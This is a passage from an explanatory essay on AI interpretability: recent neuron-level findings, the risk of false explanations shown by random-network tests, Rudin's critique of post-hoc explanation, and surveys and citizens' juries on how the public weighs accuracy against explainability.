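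Other researchers have become more optimistic about understanding a model's parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative values count separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. The two figures measure different things, and Cammarata warns that the newer one depends on what counts as a single job. He calls his view a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

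In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's answer and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron has the same effect in two unrelated contexts, promoting the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel.

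Knowing what every neuron does might still not explain a particular answer. The fever network is easy to explain because it has only two nodes. If thousands of neurons contribute to a prediction, a list of what each one does could be nearly as hard to follow as the weights.

False explanations are a further danger. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity linked to the people's emotions. Their analysis, which used a common method, made so many comparisons that some were bound to look meaningful by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Before trusting an explanation method, a hospital could try it on a random network.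 If the results look as convincing as those for the real model, the method shouldn't reassure anyone about that model.

Rudin objects more generally to adding explanations afterwards. If a simpler model reproduces everything the opaque one does, people can use the simpler model instead. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which. This is a good argument against relying on a simplified copy to justify each decision, but a weaker one against using partial findings, such as the discovery that a model treats asthma as a good sign. Such a finding can prevent deaths even if the rest of the model remains unexplained.

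### What the public would give up

In late 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 people in Britain. Only 10% thought that making the most accurate AI decision mattered more than explaining it. Nearly half wanted an explanation sometimes or always, even if that made decisions less accurate, and 31% thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. But respondents were asked about AI in general, and weren't told how much accuracy they would lose or what the consequences of a mistake would be.

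People answer differently when they consider particular decisions. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members. Each jury spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors considered three systems. One gave full explanations but was less accurate than a human expert, another gave partial explanations and was about as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate.

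| Decision | What jurors tended to prefer |
| --- | --- |
| **Diagnosing a stroke** | Accuracy |
| **Matching kidneys to transplant patients** | Accuracy |
| **Choosing job applicants to interview** | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |
| **Offering offenders rehabilitation** | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |

These results come from only 36 jurors, so they can't show what share of the public agrees. The assumption that explanations always reduce accuracy may also be wrong for hiring and criminal justice, where readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.

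Larger experiments also found that people care most about accuracy when a lot is at stake. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted AI to be understandable in almost every use, especially when a decision had serious consequences or divided up something scarce, such as vaccines. But in those same cases they were also most willing to give up understanding for accuracy.

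The jurors' reasons help explain why their answers varied by field. Someone having a stroke needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve her next application, and it can also help others notice bias in the system.
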